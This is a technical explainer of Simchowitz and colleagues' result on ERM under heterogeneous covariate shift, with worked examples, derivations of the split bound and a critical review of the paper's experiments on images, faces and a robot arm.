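# Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift: The Result of Simchowitz, Ajay, Agrawal and Krishnamurthy

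## The problem: inputs that shift by different amounts

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. A model can predict well on new examples from the same source as its training data and still fail when the source changes. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), even the large general-purpose models behind current AI products still sometimes make unacceptable errors when the data shift.

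Usually several things change at once, by different amounts. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Max Simchowitz, Anurag Ajay and Pulkit Agrawal of MIT and Akshay Krishnamurthy of Microsoft Research in New York asked which of these changes a trained predictor withstands best. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2023 and posted the final version on the preprint server arXiv that October.

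Simchowitz et al. open with the example of a four-legged robot that carries payloads over different kinds of ground. By trial and error, it has learned a policy, which is a function from sensor readings to movements. Its owners might want to know whether payloads of new shapes and sizes will cause more trouble than new terrain. They might also want to know how much a change in lighting will matter if the policy relies on a camera, or what will happen when rain falls on the sensors if it relies on touch. The paper leaves these questions open for the robot. Its aim is a theory that would let us answer such questions in advance, from properties of the model that we can check on the training data.

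A later experiment suggests how unevenly different shifts might affect performance. In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, with at most 3 kg added to its 5.6 kg base, and then tested them on five terrains at five base masses. The simplest policy, which had no mechanism for adapting, crossed ten metres without falling in 36% to 54% of runs on the four unfamiliar terrains, averaged over all the masses. Averaged over the terrains, it succeeded in 1% of runs at 2.5 times the normal base mass and in none at three times.

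A fair comparison of payload and terrain needs a common scale for the size of a shift. Tripling the base mass adds 11.2 kg, almost four times the largest load in training, but without such a scale we can't tell whether a field of stepping stones is a larger or smaller shift than that. We therefore can't conclude that payload matters more than terrain.

### Covariate shift and the standard bound

The inputs come in two groups, x and y, and the number to predict is z. Here y is an input, although many textbooks use it for the label.

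Simchowitz and colleagues consider only covariate shift, in which the frequency of the inputs changes but the expected target for each input stays the same: E_train[z | x, y] = E_test[z | x, y]. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and target changes, so an answer that was correct in training may be wrong at test time.

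Whether a heavier payload on the robot is a covariate shift depends on what the model observes. It can be one if the policy receives the load as an input. Otherwise, the same sensor readings may require a different movement when the load changes, and the assumption fails. Yang and colleagues' plain policy did not receive the load as an input, which is another reason not to treat their figures as a test of this theory.

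Simchowitz and colleagues study the standard training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses from a set of candidate functions the one with the smallest average squared error on the training examples. ERM makes no adjustment for distribution shift, yet researchers have had difficulty beating it on benchmarks with methods designed to resist shift. The paper aims to explain why ERM performs so well under shift.

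Even the best possible predictor makes errors, because z contains noise. Excess risk is the mean squared error beyond that unavoidable part. Write m(x, y) for the expected value of z given the inputs, and p(x, y) for the learned predictor. The noise averages to zero at every input, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is

excess risk of p = E[(p(x, y) − m(x, y))²].

Covariate shift keeps m the same in training and at test. Only the weights in the average change.

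The density ratio measures how much the distributions change between training and test. Simchowitz and colleagues define ν_xy as the smallest number such that every event concerning x and y jointly is at most ν_xy times as likely at test as in training. They define ν_y the same way for events that concern y alone. Both numbers are at least 1, because probabilities sum to 1 in both settings and so cannot all fall. ν_y is at most ν_xy, because an event about y is also an event about the pair. If y determined x completely, the two numbers would be equal. Simchowitz and colleagues call the shift heterogeneous when ν_xy is much larger than ν_y.

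With these definitions the standard bound takes three steps. For inputs with finitely many values, the test risk is the sum of P_test(x, y) · (p − m)² over all input pairs. Multiply and divide each term by P_train(x, y), so that it becomes the ratio P_test/P_train times the pair's contribution to the training risk. No ratio exceeds ν_xy, and no squared error is negative. Hence

test risk ≤ ν_xy × training risk.

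"Training risk" here means the excess risk averaged over the whole training distribution, not the error on the particular examples in the training set. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums and the rest of the argument is the same.

The bound can be very pessimistic. It is exact only if all of the predictor's error occurs where the ratio is at its maximum. A predictor that errs mostly on inputs that have become rarer will do better at test than in training, but the bound still multiplies its training error by ν_xy. If the test data include something that had zero probability in training, such as terrain the robot never encountered, ν_xy is infinite and the bound gives no useful limit on the test error.

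One can't always discard the ratio, though. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied kernel regression, a family of methods that control the smoothness of the fitted function through a single norm. They proved lower bounds on any method's worst-case error over all shifts whose density ratio stays below some limit B. A penalized form of regression attains those bounds up to logarithmic factors. For kernels of finite rank, which include those behind linear and polynomial regression, its error guarantee grows in proportion to B. Plain ERM over the smallest suitable ball of functions is optimal without shift, but they found that it can fall short of the best attainable rate under shift.

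A better guarantee therefore requires knowing more about the problem than the size of the largest density ratio. In linear regression, for example, comparing the second moments of the training and test inputs is enough, and these may differ far less than the densities do. Zamolodtchikov (2026) says in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* that density ratios are still the dominant tool for analysing ERM under covariate shift. Some newer theory, including Zamolodtchikov's, instead measures how much of the test data falls where training data are sparse. Simchowitz and colleagues still use density ratios, but they use two of them.

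### Two bits whose correlation reverses

In the smallest example where ν_xy and ν_y differ, each input is a single bit. The two bits agree 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test.

| x | y | Probability in training | Probability at test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |

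The largest ratio is 9, so ν_xy = 9. But y equals 1 half the time in both settings, so its distribution does not shift and ν_y = 1.

This is a spurious correlation, an association in the training data that does not hold where the model is used. In this example, it reverses. Suppose the expected target is x, but the model has learned to predict y. In training, the model is wrong only when the bits disagree, so its excess risk is 0.1. At test, its excess risk is 0.9. The standard bound also gives 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so it is exact in this case.

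Now suppose the model uses x correctly but wrongly adds y/2, predicting x + y/2. Its error is 0.5 when y = 1 and zero otherwise, so the excess risk in training is half of 0.25, or 0.125. The excess risk at test is also 0.125, because y equals 1 just as often. The standard bound allows 1.125, nine times the actual value. When an error depends on y alone, the shift should increase the excess risk by at most a factor of ν_y, but the standard bound uses only ν_xy.

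The example also shows what "x shifts more than y" has to mean. Like y, x is uniform on its own in both settings, and only the relationship between the two bits changes. The phrase therefore compares the shift in the pair with the shift in y, rather than the shift in x alone with the shift in y. In this example, one could swap the names of the two bits without changing anything. In the theory, the inputs are not interchangeable because one acts on the target in a simple way and the other in a complicated way.

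### A simple part and a complex part

Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the target is a sum:

E[z | x, y] = f⋆(x) + g⋆(y).

The functions f⋆ and g⋆ belong to known classes F and G, respectively. The observed z is f⋆(x) + g⋆(y) plus random noise. ERM picks the f in F and g in G whose sum f(x) + g(y) best fits the training examples. It fits both functions at once, and the examples don't show which part of z came from x and which from y.

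Additivity rules out interactions between the inputs. A walking robot's power draw fits the model if it is a linear function of load plus some complicated function of the terrain, but not if each extra kilogram takes more power on a slope than on flat ground. Another target that no additive predictor can represent is the function of two bits that equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Its values add up to 0 over the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) and to 2 over (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas any function of the form f(x) + g(y) has the same total over both sets of inputs.

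One way to define "simpler" for infinite classes such as F and G is to compare how many functions it takes to approximate each. Neykov and Akpinar (2019) give the standard definitions in *Lecture 4*. For a tolerance ε, a cover is a list of members of the class such that every member lies within ε of something on the list. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and the metric entropy is its logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, the metric entropy is roughly the number of bits needed to describe any member to within ε. Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues (2019) introduce the complexity of a class this way in *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory*.

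Simchowitz and colleagues measure the distance between two functions as either the root-mean-square or the largest difference between their values on a set of data points. They take the entropy for the choice of points that makes it largest.

The first example is a linear class, made up of functions w · x of ten inputs, where the weight vector w and the input vector x each have length at most 1. If two weight vectors are within ε of each other, their predictions differ by at most ε, so a cover of the ball of possible weights also gives a cover of the class. Neykov and Akpinar give an upper bound of d · log(2/ε + 1) on the entropy of a d-dimensional ball, which grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

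Lipschitz functions are far more numerous. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Such a function cannot jump, but it can bend anywhere. We can divide a d-dimensional cube into about (L/ε)^d small cells and choose separately for each cell whether the function has a bump there. Each combination of bumps gives a different function, and the logarithm of the number of combinations is proportional to the number of cells. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) confirms Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's classical estimate that the entropy is of order (L/ε)^d. For four variables and L = 1, the entropy is of order ε⁻⁴.

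| Tolerance ε | Linear, ten inputs (at most) | Lipschitz, four inputs (order of growth) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 160,000 |
| 0.01 | 53 | 100,000,000 |

The entries use natural logarithms. The last column omits a constant factor that is not known precisely, so only how the column grows is meaningful. Halving the tolerance adds about 7 to the linear entropy and multiplies the Lipschitz entropy by 16.

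F is simpler than G in this sense when its entropy grows more slowly as ε shrinks. The linear class above is simpler even though it has more inputs, so counting inputs would pick the wrong class. Simplicity depends on the functions allowed to act on an input, so the same terrain measurements would count as simple if z depended on them linearly and as complex if z depended on them through an arbitrary Lipschitz function.

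Entropy matters for learning because the training data have to single out one function from all those in the class, and a larger class takes more data. The same examples may therefore determine f⋆ more accurately than g⋆. If so, the large factor ν_xy needs to multiply only the small error in f, while the larger error in g is multiplied only by ν_y. But ERM fits f and g together on correlated inputs, so an error in one can look like a correction to the other, just as y stood in for x in the two-bit example.

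## The theorem: why shifts in the simple inputs cost less

The training data determine only the sum of f⋆ and g⋆. Adding 3 to every value of f⋆ and subtracting 3 from every value of g⋆ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so more data would not help distinguish the two pairs. If x and y are always equal, and the function f⋆ + g⋆ belongs to both classes, then f can equal the whole sum and g can be zero, or the reverse. That extreme case is harmless here, because ν_xy then equals ν_y. Usually y predicts x only in part, and g can reproduce whatever part of f(x) is predictable from y.

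Simchowitz and colleagues therefore don't require ERM to recover f⋆ itself. They define the conditional bias of f as

β_f(y) = E_train[(f − f⋆)(x) | y],

which is the average error of f among training inputs with a given y. Because β_f depends on y alone, g can cancel it by being equal to g⋆ − β_f. The rest of the error, f − f⋆ − β_f, averages to zero at every y, so no function of y can reduce it.

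In the two-bit example, suppose f is correct at x = 0 and too high by 0.1 at x = 1. In training, x is 1 for 90% of inputs with y = 1, so β_f(1) = 0.09, and for 10% of inputs with y = 0, so β_f(0) = 0.01.

### Splitting the error

The predictor's total error is (f − f⋆) + (g − g⋆). Subtracting β_f from the first part and adding it to the second changes nothing:

total error = (f − f⋆ − β_f) + (g − g⋆ + β_f).

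The mean square of this sum is the mean square of each bracket plus twice the mean of their product. In training, the mean product is zero. To see why, hold y fixed. The second bracket is then a fixed number, and the first averages to zero by the definition of β_f. This gives the first half of the paper's Lemma 3.1:

training risk = R[f] + R[g; f],

where R[f] = E_train[(f − f⋆ − β_f)²] and R[g; f] = E_train[(g − g⋆ + β_f)²].

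At test the product need not average to zero, because β_f is an average over the training distribution and x may be related to y differently at test. But (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b², so the test risk is at most twice the sum of the two mean squares at test. The first bracket depends on both inputs, so its mean square can grow by a factor of up to ν_xy. The second depends on y alone, so its mean square can grow only by a factor of ν_y. Hence

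test risk ≤ 2(ν_xy R[f] + ν_y R[g; f]).

To continue the example, let g − g⋆ = −β_f + 0.1. This g cancels the bias of f but adds an error of 0.1 everywhere.

| x | y | Probability in training | Probability at test | f − f⋆ − β_f | g − g⋆ + β_f | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
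| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Here R[f] = 0.0009 and R[g; f] = 0.01, which add up to the training risk of 0.0109. The test risk is 0.0173. The standard bound on it is 9 × 0.0109 = 0.0981, and the split bound is 2 × (9 × 0.0009 + 0.01) = 0.0362. The split bound would be 0.0181 without the factor of 2, which is unnecessary in this example because the product also averages to zero at test.

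The split bound can also be the worse of the two. Take the earlier model that predicts y when the expected target is x. Its f is zero, so R[f] = 0.09 and R[g; f] = 0.01. The split bound is 1.64, whereas the standard bound gives the exact test risk of 0.9. A little algebra shows that the split bound is smaller only when

R[f] < (1 − 2ν_y/ν_xy) × R[g; f].

So ν_xy must be more than twice ν_y, and f must account for the smaller share of the error. The lemma holds for any f and g, no matter how they were found. The harder part of the paper is showing that ERM makes R[f] small.

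### Conditional completeness

Let f̂ and ĝ be the functions that ERM picks. To show that f̂ is close to f⋆, we should compare the pair (f̂, ĝ) with (f⋆, ĝ + β_f̂) rather than (f⋆, ĝ). ERM fits ĝ together with f̂, so ĝ may include an adjustment that cancels the bias of f̂. The same adjustment would introduce an error when ĝ is paired with f⋆, and adding β_f̂ undoes it.

ERM's pair has the smallest error on the training examples of any pair in F and G, so it does at least as well there as (f⋆, ĝ + β_f̂) if ĝ + β_f̂ belongs to G. Simchowitz and colleagues call this requirement conditional completeness, which says that G must contain g + β_f for every pair (f, g) whose training risk is at most some γ². (Their statement has a minus sign, but their proof uses the plus.) They restrict the requirement to these nearly optimal pairs because the theorem also needs the functions in G to be bounded. If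 the requirement held for all pairs, one could keep adding β_f to g and eventually exceed any bound.

They call this "arguably" their only non-standard assumption, and give several cases in which it holds:

- If x and y are independent in training, β_f is a constant, so G only has to allow for adding constants.
- If x and y are jointly Gaussian and both classes are linear, the average of x given y is linear in y. So is β_f.
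- In partially linear regression, a standard model in econometrics, z is a weighted sum of the x inputs plus an unknown function of y, and x is itself a function h₀(y) plus noise. If f uses weights w where the true ones are w⋆, then β_f(y) = (w − w⋆) · h₀(y). G must have room for such combinations of the components of h₀.

The walking robot's power draw fits the third case if it is linear in the load. Then β_f is the error in the load's coefficient times the average load carried on each kind of terrain. If the owners load the robot more lightly on steep ground, G must contain functions that vary with the slope as that average load does.

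The assumption can fail in ordinary settings. If x is roughly y² and G contains only linear functions, no g can absorb the bias of f. The assumption can also fail for a class with a fixed Lipschitz constant, because g may already be as steep as the class allows where β_f adds more slope. The theorem then doesn't apply, but this doesn't show that ERM does badly. When g can't absorb the errors of f, those errors are also more likely to show up in the training loss.

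### The two theorems

The theorems are about n independent training examples with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Two rates describe how quickly the error from learning a class H shrinks as n grows. The first, rate(H), is the usual excess risk of ERM, and depends on metric entropy measured by root-mean-square distance. The second, rate⋆(H), depends on entropy measured by the largest difference, and enters the theorems only as a square. Without constants and logarithms, they are:

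| Metric entropy of H | rate(H) | rate⋆(H)² |
|---|---|---|
| d · log(1/ε) | d/n | d/n |
| ε⁻ᵖ, with p at most 2 | n^(−2/(2+p)) | 1/n |
| ε⁻ᵖ, with p above 2 | n^(−1/p) | n^(−2/p) |

The threshold is p = 2. One passage of the paper, in its Section 3.2, misprints it as 1/2.

Theorem 2 bounds the error that remains in f once g has absorbed the bias. With high probability, and again up to constants and logarithms,

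R[f̂] ≲ rate(F) + rate⋆(G)² + σ²/n.

The complexity of G still affects how well ERM learns f, but only through a squared rate, and the square of a small number is much smaller. Putting this into the split bound gives Theorem 1:

test risk ≲ ν_xy (rate(F) + rate⋆(G)² + σ²/n) + ν_y rate(G).

The standard bound would multiply the entire sum rate(F) + rate(G) by ν_xy. Both theorems assume that F has no more metric entropy than G and that n is large enough to bring the training risk below a threshold determined by γ.

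Consider the two classes compared earlier, with F linear in ten inputs and G Lipschitz in four. Let n be a million, ν_xy = 100 and ν_y = 1. The rate for F is 10/10⁶ = 0.00001. For G, p = 4, so the rate is (10⁶)^(−1/4) ≈ 0.0316 and its square is 0.001. If we leave out constants, logarithms and noise, the standard bound is

100 × (0.00001 + 0.0316) ≈ 3.16,

and the new one is

100 × (0.00001 + 0.001) + 0.0316 ≈ 0.13.

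Almost none of the 0.13 comes from the complexity of F. About three quarters of it is the squared rate of G multiplied by ν_xy, so the leftover influence of g on f is still the main cost at this sample size. That changes with more data:

| Training examples | Standard bound | New bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10.1 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 10⁶ | 3.16 | 0.13 | 24 |
| 10⁸ | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |

As n grows further, the ratio approaches ν_xy/ν_y = 100. In that limit, the leading term depends only on the shift in y, so a change in the correlation between x and y adds nothing to it. The omitted constants may be large, so the table shows how the bounds scale but can't predict the error of an actual model.

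### Where the square comes from

The proof starts from the comparison between (f̂, ĝ) and (f⋆, ĝ + β_f̂). Write h for f̂ − f⋆ − β_f̂, the part of f's error that g can't absorb, and k for ĝ − g⋆ + β_f̂, the remaining error in g. Since ERM's pair has the smaller error on the training examples, expanding the squares gives

average of h² ≤ 2 × average of (noise × h) − 2 × average of (h × k),

where all three averages are over the n training examples.

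The left side is an estimate of R[f̂]. The noise term involves only h, and its size depends on the complexity of F. Subtracting β_f̂ adds little to that complexity, because functions that are close to each other have close conditional biases. The noise term contributes rate(F).

Errors in g affect the estimate of f through the last term. The product h × k averages to zero over the whole training distribution, as in the lemma. Over a finite sample the average is not quite zero, and because ERM fits both functions to that sample, their errors could be correlated on it. The proof must therefore bound the average for all possible products at once.

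A standard tool for this is Rademacher complexity. Each training example gets a random sign, plus or minus, and the complexity is the expected value of the largest signed average that any member of the class achieves. It measures how well the class can fit random noise. Dudley's integral bounds it by integrating the square root of (metric entropy)/n over all tolerances ε, from coarse to fine. The threshold at p = 2 also comes from this integral. When the entropy is ε⁻ᵖ, its square root is ε^(−p/2), and the integral down to zero is finite only if p is below 2. For larger p, one has to stop at some positive tolerance, and the bound shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2).

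Simchowitz and colleagues extend Dudley's bound to products of functions in their Proposition 4.5. It resembles Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the sizes of its factors. Let r be the root-mean-square size of h on the examples, and let B be the bound on the functions in both classes. In the form the proof needs, and up to constants,

complexity of the products ≤ B × D₂(F, r) + r × D_∞(G).

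Here D₂(F, r) is Dudley's integral for errors in f of size at most r, and D_∞(G) is the integral for errors in g, measured by their largest value.

The factor r in front of D_∞(G) produces the squared term in Theorem 2. The left side of the comparison is about r², so if contamination from g were the only problem, we would have r² ≲ r × D_∞(G). Dividing by r gives r ≲ D_∞(G), and therefore r² ≲ D_∞(G)². This is the squared term, since D_∞(G) is of the order of rate⋆(G). Without the factor r, the same argument would give only r² ≲ D_∞(G). Orthogonal learning, a family of methods that change the training procedure, obtains a similar squared term, but here it comes from plain ERM.

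### Finite classes

The first row of the table of rates shows no gain because rate(G) and rate⋆(G)² are both d/n. There is also no gain when F and G are finite. If the logarithms of their sizes are d₁ and d₂, Theorem 1 gives a bound of order ν_xy (d₁ + d₂)/n, the same as the standard one.

This happens because D_∞(G) measures the whole of G. Once ERM has seen many examples, only functions near the best one remain plausible choices, and this fact is used in the usual analysis of ERM to reduce the error from √(d₂/n) to d₂/n. The product inequality can't be used this way for G, because a function can have a small root-mean-square value and still have a large maximum. The contamination therefore starts at √(d₂/n), and squaring reduces it only to d₂/n. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open whether this is a weakness of their analysis or a real limit of ERM.

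Theorem 3 recovers some of the gain under an extra condition, hypercontractivity. In one version, the fourth root of the mean fourth power of h must be at most a constant κ times its root-mean-square size, for every f in F. This excludes errors that are tiny on almost all inputs and large on a few rare ones. The proof can then measure both factors of the product by fourth powers instead of using the maximum for g, and the small size of g's error counts after all. The bound becomes

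test risk ≲ (ν_xy d₁ + ν_y d₂ + ν_xy d₂ κ² φ)/n, where φ = (d₂/n)^(1/2) + (d₁/d₂)^(1/4).

Suppose d₁ = 10, d₂ = 10,000 and n is a million, with the same density ratios as before. Even with κ = 1, the most favourable value, φ is about 0.28. The bound falls from about 1.0 to 0.29, a much smaller improvement than in the Lipschitz example. More data would help only up to a point, because the second term of φ doesn't depend on n. A stronger version of the condition, which limits how often h can be far above its typical size, removes that term.

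### What an upper bound leaves open

Theorems 1 and 3 give only upper bounds on the test risk. A smaller upper bound for shifts in x doesn't prove that such shifts raise the risk less than shifts in y, because the bound for y may be far above the actual risk.

The order is reversed in the following example. Let x and y be independent bits, each equal to 1 in only 1% of training examples. Suppose f is too high by 0.1 when x = 1 and correct otherwise, while g is too high by 0.1 everywhere. Then R[f] is about 0.0001 and R[g; f] is about 0.0102, so f is much more accurate than g. The training risk is 0.0103.

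| Shift at test | Better of the two bounds | Actual test risk |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 in half of cases | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| y = 1 in half of cases | 0.515 | 0.0103 |

The bound for the shift in y is 17 times as large as the bound for the shift in x. Yet the shift in y does not raise the risk, because g is equally wrong at both values of y, while the shift in x more than doubles it. Proving that shifts in the complex input are worse would also require a lower bound on how much they raise the risk. That depends on where g makes its errors, and the theorems limit only the average size of those errors.

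## The experiments: from synthetic regression to a robot arm

The bounds don't establish whether shifts in the complex input hurt performance more, so Simchowitz and colleagues ran experiments. They trained neural networks on five tasks: a synthetic regression problem, two image-recognition benchmarks, logical combinations of facial attributes, and control of a simulated robot arm. In each task they chose a simple feature and a complex one, shifted them one at a time, and compared the effects on performance. The results are averages over four replicates.

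In all five tasks, performance dropped less when the simple feature shifted than when the complex one did. The paper shows the sizes of the drops only in graphs and reports in the text only which feature's shift did more damage.

### Measuring simplicity

The theorem compares the metric entropies of F and G, but a deep network usually has no separate classes F and G, because the same network processes both features. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore use a working definition in which one feature is simpler than another if, without any distribution shift, a prediction task involving it has a smaller generalization error than an analogous task involving the other. Generalization error here is the gap between a model's performance on its training examples and on new examples from the same source.

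This definition is connected to the theory because ERM should learn a class with less entropy more accurately. Simchowitz and colleagues write that they believe the definition is the right empirical counterpart of entropy, but they don't prove it. The experiments also rely on the reverse inference, that a class with a small gap is simple, but a gap can be small for other reasons. For example, a network that fits its training data badly may do equally badly on new data and so have no gap.

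The new definition also widens the claim beyond additive targets. In the conference version of the paper, Simchowitz and colleagues propose the more general hypothesis that we can judge how well a model will withstand a shift in a feature from the complexity of the model's dependence on that feature.

The ranking tasks differ between experiments. In the synthetic problem, a network predicts f⋆(x) from x, which is close to the theory. In the image experiments, it predicts the feature from the picture, such as whether the background is land or water. In the robot arm experiment, it predicts the next state of the arm and the object while only one feature varies between episodes. The theorem is about how a feature affects the target, and a feature that is easy to recognise in a picture could still affect the target in a complicated way.

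These results were used to rank the features in the last four tasks. The figures are mean squared errors for the robot arm and accuracies for the other tasks.

| Task | Simple feature | Training / new data | Gap | Complex feature | Training / new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.04 | Bird type | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Satellite images | Region | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.05 | Land type | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.12 |
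| Faces, first pair | Bald | 0.991 / 0.988 | 0.003 | Big lips | 0.800 / 0.716 | 0.084 |
| Faces, second pair | Pale skin | 0.970 / 0.967 | 0.003 | Narrow eyes | 0.915 / 0.875 | 0.040 |
| Robot arm | Object mass | 0.062 / 0.081 | 0.019 | Joint damping | 0.183 / 0.237 | 0.054 |

### Synthetic regression

The synthetic problem follows the theory most closely. The target is f⋆(x) + g⋆(y), where f⋆ and g⋆ are two-layer neural networks with random weights. The input x has three dimensions, and f⋆ has 32 hidden units. Simchowitz and colleagues made g⋆ more complex by giving either y six dimensions or g⋆ 4,096 hidden units. When they trained networks to predict each part separately, the gap in squared error was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for f⋆, 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ for g⋆ with six-dimensional y, and 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ for g⋆ with 4,096 hidden units.

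The inputs x and y each come from one of two overlapping clusters, centred at +1 and −1 in every coordinate. In training, the +1 cluster supplies 1% of x values and, independently, 1% of y values, or about 1,000 of the 100,000 examples for each input. For testing, Simchowitz and colleagues raised the probability of this rare cluster to 10%, 20%, 50%, 90% or 99% for one input and left it at 1% for the other.

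The squared error increased less under shifts in x. (The paper describes the error as "declining" less, which evidently means worsening less.) This held both for a network of the form f(x) + g(y) and for a single network that received x and y together, with nothing in its design to separate them. The result supports the paper's remark that the problem must have the additive structure, but the learning algorithm doesn't have to enforce it.

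The density ratio also puts the two shifts on a common scale. It is largest on the far side of the rare cluster, where it approaches the cluster's test probability divided by 0.01. Raising that probability to 0.99 for either input therefore gives a maximum ratio of 99. When y has three dimensions and g⋆ has 4,096 hidden units, the shifts in x and y are identical, so any consistent difference in the damage they cause must come from the functions.

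However, x and y are independent in training and at test, so g has no bias to absorb except a constant. For inputs that are independent in training, Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a refined bound, in which the largest ratio for x alone multiplies the error in f. A shift in x then inflates only the error in f, and likewise for y and g. A shift in y unsurprisingly increases the total error more if g has the larger error to begin with. This experiment doesn't test the difficult part of the theorem, which concerns correlated inputs.

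### Birds and satellite images

Waterbirds is a benchmark for telling waterbirds from landbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, waterbirds are more likely to appear on water and landbirds on land. Simchowitz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, then varied the proportion of land backgrounds in the test set while keeping the proportion of waterbirds fixed, and vice versa. Accuracy varied less when the proportion of backgrounds changed than when the proportion of birds did.

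They used the same method on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images from five regions of the world, training the network to predict the type of land use. They shifted the region by varying the share of images from Africa, and the land type by varying the share of images that show zoos. Accuracy again varied less with the region. The ranking of the features is a little less secure than for Waterbirds. The definition requires a test set with the same distribution as the training set, and they sampled one for Waterbirds. For FMoW they used the standard test set, and they don't say whether its distribution matches.

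A more serious problem is that in both benchmarks the complex feature is the label itself, so shifting it changes the balance of the classes. Suppose a network recognises 80% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds. If the share of waterbirds rises from 20% to 80%, accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.83, even though the network's accuracy on each kind of bird hasn't changed. The satellite test is even more sensitive to this. As the share of zoos grows, overall accuracy approaches the accuracy on zoos alone, which might be much better or worse than on other land types. Increasing the share of African images, by contrast, still leaves a mixture of land types.

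One could distinguish between the two explanations by training a network to classify the background and then shifting the background and the bird type in turn. Background shifts should still increase error less than bird-type shifts if simplicity is the explanation, but more if the label is. Simchowitz and colleagues don't report such a test.

They also don't say how they paired birds with backgrounds in the Waterbirds test sets. A test set with half waterbirds and half water backgrounds could have every bird on its usual background or every bird on the wrong one. The proportions of both features are the same in either case, as in the two-bit example. The pairing matters because image classifiers can rely largely on simple spurious features such as backgrounds, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found.

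### Combining two facial attributes

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces labelled for 40 attributes. Simchowitz and colleagues first trained one network to recognise all 40 and used its results to choose two pairs, baldness with big lips and pale skin with narrow eyes. They then trained networks to predict whether a face has at least one attribute of a pair (OR), or exactly one (XOR), so neither attribute is itself the label. At test, they varied the proportion of faces with one attribute and kept the proportion with the other fixed. For both pairs, accuracy fell less when the simple attribute shifted.

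These targets go beyond the theorem because neither is additive. XOR, the function of two bits used as an example earlier, cannot be written as a sum f(x) + g(y), and neither can OR. For any such sum, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the values at the other two inputs, but for OR the totals are 1 and 2. OR is still closer to additive than XOR, since one can compute it by adding the two bits and checking whether the total is at least 1, while no such threshold works for XOR.

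A small calculation suggests why the pattern might hold for XOR anyway. Suppose the network always recognises baldness, misses half of all big lips, and wrongly reports big lips on 20% of other faces, whether or not the person is bald. Every mistake about the lips then produces a wrong answer. If the share of faces with big lips rises from 20% to 80%, the error rate rises from 0.26 to 0.44, while changing the share of bald faces has no effect. This is the same idea as in the split bound, where the simple part contributes little error for a shift to inflate. The result depends on the two kinds of lip mistake having different rates. If the network misjudged 28% of faces with big lips and 28% of those without, changing the share of big lips would not affect the error rate either.

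For OR, the same assumptions imply that accuracy should rise as bald faces become more common, because the label doesn't depend on the lips if the person is bald. Some of the apparent resilience to baldness may therefore come from the OR function.

The ranking itself is open to question. Bald people are uncommon in celebrity photographs, so a classifier that always answered "not bald" would have high accuracy and almost no gap. The small gap for baldness might reflect its rarity as well as its simplicity. Brown hair has the smallest gap of the 40 attributes, 0.001, so it is among the simplest by the working definition. But the network's accuracy on brown hair in new faces is 0.885, only slightly above the 0.875 for narrow eyes, one of the two attributes chosen as complex.

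Big lips and narrow eyes have the two largest gaps in the list. Choosing extremes makes an effect easier to detect, but two of 780 possible pairs are too few to show how well the gap predicts resilience in general.

### A simulated robot arm

In the last task, a network controls a robot arm that pushes a cube to a goal. It learned by imitating 1,000 trajectories of an expert policy that Simchowitz and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. For each trajectory, the cube's mass was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 15, and the damping of the arm's joints, which resists their movement, from one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The network receives both values as inputs, so this task is closer to a covariate shift than the walking robot task, where the plain policy could not observe the robot's load.

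To rank the features, they trained models to predict the next state from 100 trajectories in which only the mass varied, and from another 100 in which only the damping varied. On new trajectories, the mean squared error was 0.081 for mass and 0.237 for damping. (Simchowitz and colleagues give these as test errors in the conference version, alongside training errors of 0.062 and 0.183. The final version presents them as training errors, apparently because part of a sentence dropped out.) Their explanation is that the mass matters only while the arm touches the cube, whereas the damping affects every movement.

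The gap is almost three times as large for damping. But both models' errors are about 30% higher on new data than on training data, so the gaps are nearly equal relative to training error. The definition doesn't specify whether to compare absolute or relative gaps when one task has larger errors.

At test time, Simchowitz et al. increased the standard deviation of one feature and kept the distribution of the other fixed. The success rate fell less when the mass was the feature that varied more widely. This result doesn't follow directly from the theorem, which bounds the squared error of single predictions, while success depends on a sequence of up to 60 actions. An early mistake changes the positions the arm must act from later, so the policy itself can cause further distribution shift.

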